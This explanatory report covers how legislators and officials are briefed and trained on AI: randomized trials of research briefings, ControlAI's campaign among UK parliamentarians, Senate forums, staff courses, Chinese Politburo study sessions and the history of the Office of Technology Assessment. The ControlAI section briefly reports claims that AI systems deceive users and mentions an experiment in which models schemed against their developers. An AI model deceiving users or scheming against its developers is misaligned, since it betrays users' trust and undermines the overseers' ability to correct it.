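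Crowley and colleagues surveyed congressional staff before the project and again about six months later. In the second survey, staff in the collaboration placed 7% more value on research as a way of understanding issues. This is conceptual use, which Carol Weiss thought was the most common kind. They did not place more value on using research to design a policy directly, or to defend or attack an existing proposal.

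The 7% result is fragile. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 25 tries, and Crowley and colleagues made three such comparisons. The respondents had also spent time with friendly researchers and may have wanted to be polite. Most were legislative assistants and aides, so the survey does not show what members of Congress thought.

Politeness is less likely to explain changes in bills. In the first six months, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained language about research. The share of offices that introduced at least one bill with such language was 23% higher in the collaboration group. If the groups were equal in size, that means between six and eleven additional offices, depending on whether the figure is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Offices in the two groups were equally likely to introduce a bill on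 children and families, so the collaboration seems to have affected the content of the bills rather than whether offices introduced them.

That is impressive for a few meetings, but the measure is generous. The coders counted bills that called for a new study as well as bills that referred to existing ones, and a legislator can ask for a study to put off a decision. Nobody assessed whether the bills described the research correctly or would have helped children.

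The researchers changed too. Those in the control group came to know less about lobbying rules, saw less value in policy work for their own research, and did less of it. Those in the collaboration learned more about the rules and saw more value in policy work, and their contact with policymakers did not fall significantly. The project seems to have kept them engaged with policy, which matters if lawmakers want experts to remain available.

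### What carries over to AI

The organising work should transfer best to AI, because briefings on frontier models, like those on foster care, need someone to find out what an office needs, find a suitable expert and arrange a meeting. Crowley and colleagues think other disciplines could use the approach, and collaborators in Texas ran a smaller version with about 20 state legislators. But Crowley and colleagues also acknowledge that it depends on prior work and existing relationships, which many organisations lack.

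The first step, finding out what an office needs, may be harder with AI. An aide who handles child welfare probably knows which questions the office keeps running into, but one who has used a chatbot only to polish speeches may not know to ask about AI agents. An adviser on AI may therefore have to begin with a demonstration, rather than wait for requests, and find out the office's needs afterwards.

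Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster than evidence about parenting programmes. Zelizer's faulty bill is the closest parallel in these trials to an AI briefing, because the facts changed between the meeting and the vote. An AI adviser would have to return with corrections, which would require the lasting contact with lawmakers that the Research-to-Policy Collaboration tried to set up.

Zelizer's results may overstate the effect of briefings on AI for another reason. The state had 579 registered lobbyists, none of whom represented veterans, and the legislature had no committee on veterans' affairs, so his page of facts had very little competition. Legislators hear about AI from companies, campaigners and the news, and some already have firm opinions, so one more page would probably persuade fewer of them. Zelizer makes a similar point about prominent issues in general, and doubts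 that a one-page report would change a US senator's mind about Obamacare.

### What nobody has measured

None of these trials tested whether a briefing improves a lawmaker's judgement of what AI can do, either the next day or six months later. Researchers can track leaders' knowledge for that long. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article by Crowley and Scott in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes an experiment with more than 400 community leaders who were trying to reduce drug and alcohol use among young people. Over five years, leaders who worked together in a structured partnership became twice as likely as the control group to identify a programme backed by evidence, and nearly three times as likely to understand how to run it properly. However, these leaders were school staff, police officers and parents who worked on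 one problem for years, while a legislator may spend only an hour on AI before moving to another subject.

A trial for AI could brief half of a group of willing offices now and the other half six months later. Just before the second round of briefings, every office would judge a claim that omitted its date and test setup. The claim would be about a model released after the first briefings, to distinguish people who had learned how to judge such claims from people who remembered older models' scores. If 40% of unbriefed offices noticed the missing details and a briefing raised that to 60%, the researchers would need about 95 offices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is twice the size of the trial in Congress, and too many for most single chambers of a state legislature.

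The trial should also measure legislators' confidence, because a briefing that made them more confident but no more accurate could do harm, yet would look like a success if researchers counted only clicks or cosponsors. None of these experimenters gave lawmakers two experts who disagreed, as a conscientious aide would for a briefing on the future pace of AI.

All of these trials took place in the United States, with legislators, their staff or local leaders. There are too few ministers and heads of government for a randomized trial, and they would probably not agree to one, so knowledge about briefing them comes from practical experience.

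## Which kinds of briefing and training are used, and what has each achieved?

Officials learn about AI in sessions that last from 45 minutes to eight weeks. The organisers include campaigners, universities, think tanks, congressional leaders and the Chinese Communist Party. Several sessions have led to signatures, bills or policy plans, but none of the organisers appears to have tested whether participants understood AI better afterwards.

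| Format | Time | Audience | Speakers | Request to the audience | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI meetings, UK | 45 minutes | Usually one parliamentarian | Campaign staff | Sign a public statement | 125 signatures, two debates, a bill |
| Senate AI Insight Forums, 2023 | Nine sessions in one autumn | Senators and staff | More than 150 experts | None | A policy roadmap |
| House roundtable, April 2026 | One session | Subcommittee members | Executives, academics, think tanks | Various policy proposals | No reported result |
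| Stanford boot camp | Three days | About 25 to 30 congressional staff | Mostly academics | None | A certificate |
| Foundation for American Innovation course | Eight weeks, part-time | 20 conservative policy professionals | More than ten experts | None | Membership of a network |
| Politburo study session, China | Two hours | The party's top leaders | One professor | None | Published remarks by Xi Jinping |

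ControlAI is the only organiser in the table that asks each person for a specific public act. Its results look the clearest partly because that act, a signature, is easy to count.

### Forty-five minutes with ControlAI

ControlAI's staff are openly issue advocates in Pielke's sense. García Martínez at first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she began contacting others without an introduction, and more of them agreed to meet than she expected. When an office did not reply, she wrote again, because she thought a busy office answers whatever is at the top of its inbox. Before each meeting, she checked what the parliamentarian had said about AI in Hansard, the official record of debates.

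ControlAI's staff open the meeting by showing the parliamentarian a one-sentence statement from 2023, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and the list of people who signed it. The signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The staff start this way because parliamentarians will want to know why they should believe a small campaign group that says AI could cause human extinction.

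The staff then explain why these people are worried. They say developers grow AI systems from data instead of writing the rules, so when a system deceives its users, no engineer programmed it to. García Martínez reports this surprises many parliamentarians. She may also mention a two-minute video about an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers, or point out that engineers have to show a bridge is safe before anyone drives over it. She also brings newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep.

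Some parliamentarians object that chief executives exaggerate the dangers to attract investment. The staff reply that scientists outside the companies share the concern, and that some employees risked losing millions of dollars in shares to speak out. This is a reasonable answer, but García Martínez's account of the method includes no step in which the parliamentarian hears from a scientist who thinks extinction unlikely. A list of famous, serious people who are worried does not show how many equally serious people disagree.

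Finally, the staff ask the parliamentarian to sign ControlAI's statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested. One parliamentarian interrupted halfway through the explanation to ask what they could do about the problem. Since then, García Martínez has brought up the next steps earlier in the conversation.

Few parliamentarians seem to get a second session. In her follow-up post, García Martínez counts more than 150 meetings up to February 2026, 140 of them first briefings. That leaves little more than ten follow-up meetings, although the staff may keep in touch by email. A single briefing in early 2025 would not have covered the models released since.

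### One in three, one in two

By mid-May 2025, about 24 of the roughly 70 parliamentarians García Martínez had met, or one in three, had signed. lgonza and a co-author report in an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum that there were 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had by then held more than 160 meetings, with a conversion rate of about 48.5%.

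The 48.5% covers only people who did not support the cause before their meeting, and it leaves out everyone who signed without one. That is why it is lower than the almost four in five that dividing 125 by 160 gives. If ControlAI had met 160 new parliamentarians, one at a time, the 48.5% rate would give about 78 signatures, and roughly 47 of the 125 would have signed by email, or in person before the meeting began. The evaluation attributes only five to ten signatures to the emails that constituents sent through ControlAI's website.

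The rise from one in three to nearly one in two also has more than one possible explanation. If 24 of the first 70 people signed and 78 of the first 160 did, then 54 of the later 90 signed, or 60%. The staff may have become better at explaining the issue, or some people from the early meetings may have signed months later, which would make the later meetings look more successful than they were.

Selection probably also explains part of the rise. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, and that recruitment became much easier after 40 or 50, when supporters began introducing their colleagues. An MP who agrees to a meeting on the recommendation of a friend who has signed is more likely to sign than one who answered an email from a stranger. The conversion rate therefore can't predict how many of the remaining parliamentarians would sign. It would help to know how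 many people ignored or declined ControlAI's invitations, but ControlAI has not published those figures.

### What a signature shows

García Martínez describes a public stance as a "tangible, verifiable signal" that a lawmaker understands the issue and cares about it. It is certainly a sign of commitment. Several staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but lawmakers did sign one.

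A signature is weaker evidence that an MP understands the issue. The statement first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on extinction risk. It then praises specialised AI, warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. An MP who wanted AI companies regulated could sign it without being able to explain why anyone might lose control of an AI system. Another MP might fully understand the argument and reject it, and that meeting would count as a failure in ControlAI's conversion rate.

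Some signatories already knew about AI. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among its supporters. His support helps the campaign, but it is hardly evidence that a briefing taught him about the subject.

Speeches are somewhat better evidence, because a speaker has to put the argument into words and may face questions. García Martínez reports that MPs called for a ban on superintelligence in debates and newspaper articles in December 2025. But she designs her briefings to be easy to repeat, so a fluent speech may show only that the speaker remembers the talking points. Asking a signatory for the best argument against the campaign's position would be a harder test.

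### How fast was the campaign?

The evaluation called ControlAI's outreach one of the fastest and most resource-efficient campaigns it had found in recent British political history. Members of Torchbearer Community wrote it and declare an obvious potential conflict of interest, because their group works with ControlAI and some ControlAI staff helped to found it. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and could comment on the draft. The evaluators published their comparison so that others could criticise it.

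ControlAI recruited 125 parliamentarians in 16 months, or about 94 a year, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign, recruited about 45 a year. But only about half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories were MPs, and each campaign recruited about 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, won the support of 87 MPs in about 12 months.

The 16 months start in December 2024, whereas García Martínez says the briefings began that September. An earlier start would make ControlAI's pace slower.

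ControlAI had fewer advantages than the People's Pledge. It had about three people working on Parliament, no contacts there and an unfamiliar subject, while the People's Pledge had a wealthy Labour donor as chairman and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. The comparison is fair evidence that a small team can quickly recruit politicians to a new cause, but it wasn't designed to measure what they learned.

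### From signatures to a bill

Two House of Lords debates on superintelligence followed the briefings. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. He drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it.

The requests grew more ambitious over the summer. By July, Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the effort with ControlAI, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime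 Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government said the bill was not the right approach. ControlAI drafted the bill, and bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes.

The letter also asked Burnham to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November he warned a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than human control, and said he wanted a G20 deal. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, so there may be a connection.

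Burnham had other reasons to worry. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he also told the committee of evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Either could have led to the same speech. The bill and the amendment are easier to attribute to ControlAI, because its staff helped to write them.

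ControlAI now uses the method abroad. Andrea (2026), writing for the organisation, says its work led to a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk, where two of its staff testified. ControlAI had one staff member in Canada and one in Germany, who together had briefed more than 100 lawmakers by March 2026.

### Group sessions in Congress

A group session lets politicians hear experts disagree, which a meeting with one campaigner rarely does. The US Senate tried this on a large scale in 2023, beginning with three briefings for all senators that summer, one of them classified. On 11 July, Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, and Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, briefed senators on how AI could affect national security and the American military's offensive and defensive capabilities. Akin's *Senate Convenes Second and Third AI Briefings* (2023) records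 that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, said afterwards that comprehensive legislation would take months, not years.

A classified session lets officials describe threats and weapons they cannot discuss in public. But senators cannot repeat what they hear to an outside scientist to check it, so they depend on the agencies both for the information and for any corrections.

Schumer and three colleagues, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, held nine AI Insight Forums that autumn. The subjects included jobs, elections, privacy, copyright and national security. Senators moderated, and the group wanted experts to challenge each other. More than 150 experts took part, or about 17 per forum. In a two-hour session, each would have about seven minutes to speak, even if the senators said nothing.

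Critics objected before the first forum met. Lazzaro (2023), in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, listed the expected guests, including Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang and a few ethics researchers. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, called it the room to assemble "when your staffers want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities". The criticism was fair for the opening session but less so for the series as a whole, because the organisers sought trade unions, civil rights leaders and academics for each forum.

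They also kept the public and the press out. Executives may speak more frankly in private, and senators may be readier to ask basic questions. García Martínez found that British parliamentarians valued the chance to ask "silly questions". But outsiders can't correct a false claim that nobody in the room challenged. The Senate group partly made up for this by publishing the guests' written statements, though these don't include the senators' questions or the answers.

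The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024. It encouraged Senate committees to consider laws on subjects such as deepfakes and worker training, and proposed at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI innovation, a figure the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had already recommended. This looks like the pattern Weiss described, in which politicians use expert sessions to build support for an existing idea. The forums may still have helped senators see where they agreed, but the comprehensive law that Schumer had expected within months did not pass in that Congress.

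The House Oversight Committee's subcommittee roundtable of 16 April 2026 was smaller and less focused. Executives, academics and policy experts met lawmakers to discuss "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". One member worried that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots. Others raised fake pornography, energy use, and the possibility that an AI model would refuse to help the military kill somebody. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on the website of Congressman Dave Min, reports that the conversation soon turned to whether AI might become a bigger problem than any other facing the country.

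Congressman Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill everyone, but that the government should still fund AI safety research because people need to know more about how the models work. Answering an hour of such varied questions well would take a computer scientist, a military lawyer, an energy economist and several others.

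The roundtable was probably more useful to the experts, who learned what was on members' minds. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration also set out to learn this first. Each member could have received a short reply the following week from a specialist in the subject he or she had raised, but the news report mentions no such plan.

### Courses for staff

Courses give people more time, and most participants are staff. The best-known is the Congressional Boot Camp on AI, which the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has run every summer since 2022. The boot camp invites applications from permanent mid-level and senior staff in both parties, and covers flights, lodging and meals.

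Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the programme for August 2026, lists 15 sessions over three days, most of them an hour long. The first day covers data, computer chips, safety and governance. The next two cover areas such as health care, schools, energy, war and law, and include visits to a robotics centre and a national laboratory. The last hour of teaching on the final day covers AI agents. An aide would leave with an overview of the subject and the names of several dozen people to call, which may be more useful than the details.

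Attendance has stayed small. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* used travel disclosures to count 24 staff in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, split almost evenly between the parties. The 2026 programme lists 24. Some of them already knew a lot about AI, such as an aide who had worked on the House's bipartisan AI task force. Others handled health, energy or the federal budget. They probably gain more from a course, because AI now comes up in their work whether or not they chose to work on it.

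The course also goes out of date, like any briefing. The first one, described in Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022), covered deepfakes, foundation models and competition with China, and ended less than four months before ChatGPT came out. Former participants would need a refresher. New staff can apply every year, but the programme does not appear to offer regular updates to earlier groups.

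The speakers have their own interests. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was due to speak at one dinner, and John Hennessy, who chairs the board of Google's parent company, at another. The organisers also used their welcome note to argue for more public funding of academic research, which would benefit Stanford. These interests don't make the teaching wrong, but aides should also hear about energy and chips from other people.

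The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, runs an eight-week AI policy course that people can take while working. In summer 2026 the course was called the *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*, and the think tank offered 20 places and promised more than ten expert speakers. It has renamed the course the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* for winter 2027, using the US administration's term for all AI, not only systems smarter than people. Participants meet technologists and policy experts every week and go on a weekend retreat. This fellowship is a course, unlike fellowships that place scientists in congressional offices.

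An eight-week course has an advantage over three days at Stanford, because participants can try out an answer at work and come back the next week if it fails. People may also speak more freely among political allies. But one of the course's stated questions is what a conservative vision for AI policy looks like, so it builds a political network as well as teaching a subject. The R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* similarly offers House and Senate staff the institute's own perspective. García Martínez, who met politicians from all the main British parties, found that their backgrounds affected the conversation more than their party did. This is one adviser's impression, but it suggests that a mixed group would not need separate explanations of the technology for each party.

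### The Politburo's study sessions

Heads of government rarely have even a free afternoon for training, but China's leaders set aside regular time for it. The Politburo, the roughly two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, holds regular "collective study" sessions of about two hours. An outside academic or a government expert usually gives a lecture. The sessions cover topics that the general secretary considers a priority, according to ChinaTalk.

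Two of these sessions have been about AI. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured at the first in October 2018. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, an expert on pattern recognition, lectured at the second on 25 April 2025. Zheng also made suggestions for the leaders' work, according to the official report, as translated by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

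The public knows very little about what the two men taught. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that the fullest public account of each session is a report by the state news agency Xinhua, which concentrates on the remarks of Xi Jinping, who chaired both. In 2025 Xi called for self-reliance, practical applications and AI development in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction". Outsiders cannot tell whether Zheng persuaded him of any of this at the session, or whether Xi chose the subject because he had already decided what to say.

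The published remarks also prompt declarations of support. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reports that provincial leaders quickly endorsed Xi's directives after the 2025 session. These declarations resemble ControlAI's signatures but are even weaker evidence of understanding, because a provincial official risks much more by staying silent than a British MP does.

The format brings a country's most powerful people together to listen to a scientist, which no campaigner or university can arrange. But they hear only one lecturer, chosen by the system they run. The two AI sessions were also six and a half years apart, though the leaders presumably received other advice in between. A democratic cabinet could schedule similar sessions, invite two experts who disagree, and meet on AI at least twice a year.

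### Demonstrations and crisis games

Politicians who have only used a chatbot for small tasks may learn more by watching AI do something difficult. García Martínez jokes that a robot doing a backflip gives a stronger sense of what is coming than any polished pitch. The Stanford course takes participants to see robots for a similar reason.

Demonstrations are persuasive, but they can mislead because the presenter chooses the task and a recording shows only the attempt that worked. A minister who watches an AI agent break into a test network should ask how many attempts it needed, how much help it had, and whether last year's model could do the same.

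In a scenario exercise, officials act out a crisis and make the decisions themselves. One of the better-documented examples is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI in which players act as governments and AI companies. In each round they decide, for example, whether to invest in more powerful systems, spend more on safety, pass a regulation or negotiate with a rival. A facilitator works out the consequences and describes the changed world, and the players have to respond.

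In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox reported trying the game at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants. They mainly wanted to train AI developers and policy professionals, not ministers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games. Races between players tended to make the game world less stable. International agreements often emerged but were hard to keep, and sudden crises could change everybody's plans.

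Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe the game gives players a sense of how complicated AI policy is. They base this on what facilitators saw rather than on a comparison of players' knowledge or decisions with those of people who had not played. The game's results also depend on its rules. If the designers make racing rewarding and agreements fragile, players will race and break agreements, and may mistake the outcome for evidence about the real world.

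A government could get more reliable results from such a game by using its own officials, laws and telephone numbers. Whenever the players needed a fact that nobody in the room knew, someone would write down the question and the name of the person they would call. If a question had no name beside it, the government would know that it needed to find an expert on it before a real crisis.

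## What permanent sources of technical advice can a legislature have?

A legislature can employ its own experts, so that members can ask about AI without relying on somebody who is selling a product or running a campaign. These experts can work in a separate technology office, in the legislature's audit or research agencies, or on committee staff. It can also borrow experts for a year or so through fellowships. The US Congress has tried all of these. It closed its technology office in 1995, and some members are still trying to bring it back.

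### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

In the 1960s Congress got much of its scientific advice from government agencies that were seeking funding from it. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money", according to the Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*. An AI company that advises a legislator on how strictly to regulate AI has a similar conflict of interest.

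In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to carry out technology assessment, the study of a technology's workings, effects and policy options on behalf of a legislature. The office began work in January 1974, according to its last annual report.

OTA studies usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee. The chair could also ask on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's board could also start a study, as could its director after consulting the board, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. The board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and the chairmanship alternated between the Senate and the House.

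OTA's staff then brought together a panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another. The staff hired contractors for specialist work and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The finished report set out options without recommending one, which made OTA, at least by design, an honest broker in Pielke's sense. Its reports averaged 100 to 300 pages, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which wants Congress to revive the office (CSRL, 2026).

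OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. That is roughly 34 for each year it was open. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. The law capped its staff at 143 employees for its last decade, so later counts of about 200 people probably include contractors.

### Why Congress closed it

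Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995 and closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as part of their effort to shrink the government. This saved $22 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). Ron Packard, the congressman in charge of the legislature's budget, admitted that OTA had "done a good job". But he argued that it duplicated the work of the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), which audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions.

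Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the research service was already busy. GAO's later record supports him. It published its first technology assessment in 2002, seven years after OTA closed, and had published only 16 by April 2020. If the other agencies had been doing the same work as OTA, they should have produced more assessments.

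The complaint about speed was fairer. A full report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said reports often arrived well after Congress had decided. OTA's staff also gave briefings, testified and wrote short memoranda, so members did not always have to wait for a full report. But 18 months would be far too long for a report on what AI systems can do. An accurate briefing on that subject can be out of date within six months, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. A slow, thorough report would suit questions that change more slowly, such as who should pay when an AI agent causes damage.

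The most damaging complaint against the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was that it was politically biased. In 1984 OTA published a paper questioning whether President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles would work, and the Pentagon asked it to withdraw the paper. OTA's director, John Gibbons, chose three analysts to review the paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence and pointed out that experts at a national weapons laboratory had questioned the paper's accuracy. Rush Holt, a former congressman, said years later that OTA had said the technology wouldn't work as claimed because it clearly wouldn't.

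A legislator without technical training would have struggled to tell whether the paper was biased or merely unwelcome. If analysts at an AI office found that a system the president had praised did not work, legislators would have the same difficulty judging that finding. The reviewers' verdict would be harder to dismiss if they included a known supporter of the system.

OTA had also looked partisan in its early years. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), Erica Goldman describes how board members had their own aides working inside the office. By 1977 the first director had resigned, and a newspaper columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the agency. The board then withdrew from hiring and from choosing panels. In 1988 an Associated Press headline called OTA a "nonpartisan player", though Senator Jesse Helms that same year called its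 work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted".

Goldman thinks OTA eventually won trust but closed because too few members used it. This fits with the fact that most members could not request a study, so they had little to lose when OTA closed. The other explanations could also be true, since a Republican who thought OTA leaned left had even less reason to save it.

Cost was a weak reason for closing the Office of Technology Assessment completely, because a cheaper alternative had been proposed. The plan would have moved the office's work into the Congressional Research Service, cut its budget to $15 million and eliminated 50 of its roughly 190 jobs. The Senate Appropriations Committee feared that the merger would harm the research service, and the plan failed.

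### What the remaining agencies can do

GAO has taken over more of OTA's work than any other agency. Its first assessment, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, drew on advice from 35 outside experts. Congress had asked for results by June 2002, and the report came out that November. In 2019 GAO created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff. The team now has more than 100, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* in Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy.

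That makes it look almost as large as OTA, but the team also audits federal science programmes and writes guides to managing technical projects. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

The team also has less legal protection than OTA had. Congress built it up through instructions attached to yearly budgets and never passed a law giving GAO the job of technology assessment, so a later Congress could shrink the team without repealing a law. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) is a draft bill that would make the team permanent. The commission published the draft in July, while it was still looking for a member of Congress to sponsor the bill.

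The Congressional Research Service is better suited to a member who needs an answer quickly. It has to cover every subject before Congress, so it can't give AI as much attention as a specialist office would. CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* points out that the service need not share an answer with anyone except the member who asked. This privacy lets a senator ask a basic question about AI without embarrassment. But if 20 senators ask the same question, the other 80 may never see the answer, whereas a summary of each OTA report was available to every member.

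In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which reviews how government bodies work, studied these arrangements for Congress. It found several gaps, which Takano (2024), a Democratic congressman who wants OTA back, listed for the House committee that sets Congress's own budget. Members lacked reports that were quicker to produce than a full assessment, early warnings about new technology, people to discuss problems with, and help finding outside experts. Congress has since given both agencies more money for science and technology.

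Congress has not taken up the academy's other main recommendation, an office led by a science and technology adviser. The adviser would help committees recruit specialists who could read the technical reports and apply them to a bill. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), another draft bill, would create such an office.

A 200-page assessment of AI agents is of little use to a committee if nobody there has time to read it, and reopening OTA would not fix the shortage of committee staff. Congressional committees have just over half as many staff as they did at their peak in the early 1990s, according to Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*. Lenhart thinks the shortage has led to shallow investigations and to bills that lobbyists heavily influence or even write.

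### The attempt to rebuild the office

On 29 October 2026 four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. The Republican, Jay Obernolte, has also helped draft a law on frontier models. The office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks (Will 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). It would also carry out longer assessments, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*.

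The two-week deadline addresses the old complaint about speed and might also give more members a reason to use the office. But urgent questions could crowd out the longer studies, because members will complain about a late answer sooner than about a delayed study of a problem they haven't yet noticed. The office would probably need separate staff for each kind of work.

Some of the staff could be scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups, serving for up to a year. An engineer fresh from an AI company would know how frontier models work now, which a career official might not. But the engineer would leave just as the office had come to rely on that knowledge, and might be returning to a company that the office's advice affects.

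The bill does not set a budget. Supporters most recently asked for $6 million, and CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* reports that 34 representatives signed the 2025 letter requesting it. OTA's final budget was about $45 million in today's money, or $225,000 for each of its 200 jobs. At that rate, $6 million would pay for about 27 people. They might be able to produce the two-week answers on AI, but the office is also meant to cover fusion energy and biotechnology.

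Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent of OTA would now cost closer to $100 million a year. He also thinks it would have to work differently, because committees matter less in Congress than they did in the 1990s. If he is right, an office that took requests mainly from committee chairs would have even fewer users than OTA had.

Congress could reopen OTA without a new law, since it never repealed the 1972 act and would only have to fund the office and appoint a board. It came close in 2019, when the House approved $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier request that passed in committee and was then dropped in the same way.

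The new bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January. Lenhart points out that Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker of the House that month, didn't include any plan to rebuild Congress's expertise in his published priorities. Kosar says few politicians want to argue for more staffers, because voters tend to think Congress already has too many.

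### Offices that survived in Europe

Germany kept its equivalent of OTA. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a public research university, runs the office for the German parliament, the Bundestag, so its researchers stay in place when the government changes. They published a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch. Transformer says they could do this so quickly because the office already existed.

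This is plausible, because nobody had to find money, hire staff or set up a board before the work could start. It also shows that technology assessment need not take 18 months. But quick publication isn't evidence that members of the Bundestag read the study or changed their minds. The study predates the wide use of AI agents.

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology concentrates on shorter work and is best known for POSTnotes, briefings of about four pages that outside experts review before publication. An MP can read one on the way to a debate. Four pages is enough to explain what an AI agent is and where researchers disagree, but it leaves little room to compare policies in detail.

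The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, made up of members of the parliament, chooses subjects to study and commissions much of the research from outside institutes. It can therefore hire a specialist in AI for one study and a specialist in gene editing for the next. But the researchers who know a study best don't work for the parliament, and may be unavailable when a member has a question about it two years later.

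### Technologists on loan

Fellowships place specialists in politicians' offices, where they work alongside the regular staff. An outside organisation recruits the fellows and usually pays them, which raises the question of whether its funders affect the advice. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts in emerging technology in both Congress and federal agencies.

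Fellows matter in Congress because few regular staff specialise in AI. In October 2026, no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, according to Irwin (2026) in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is...* Most offices assign AI to an aide who also covers several other subjects. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, is recruiting a fellow to work only on AI from January.

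A fellow can read a draft bill and tell the member within hours that a definition makes no technical sense, which an office like OTA could not do. But the fellow works for one politician, so other members don't see the advice, and the fellow's job is to help that politician succeed. A fellow who thinks a bill is a bad idea can say so in private but may still have to help write it.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn calls fellowships "a good start" and contrasts them with AI companies' lobbyists, who are offering lawmakers draft bills. Kosar also thinks fellowships are useful, but asks why Congress borrows experts when it could hire them.

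### One fellow's bill

Kiri Wagstaff's year in the Senate shows what a fellow can achieve. She is a computer scientist who spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where her work included operating a Mars rover. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has long placed scientists in government, recruited her in 2023 as one of six "rapid response" fellows to work on AI. She interviewed on 15 August, was offered the job three days later, and flew to Washington on 30 August. She joined the office of Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona.

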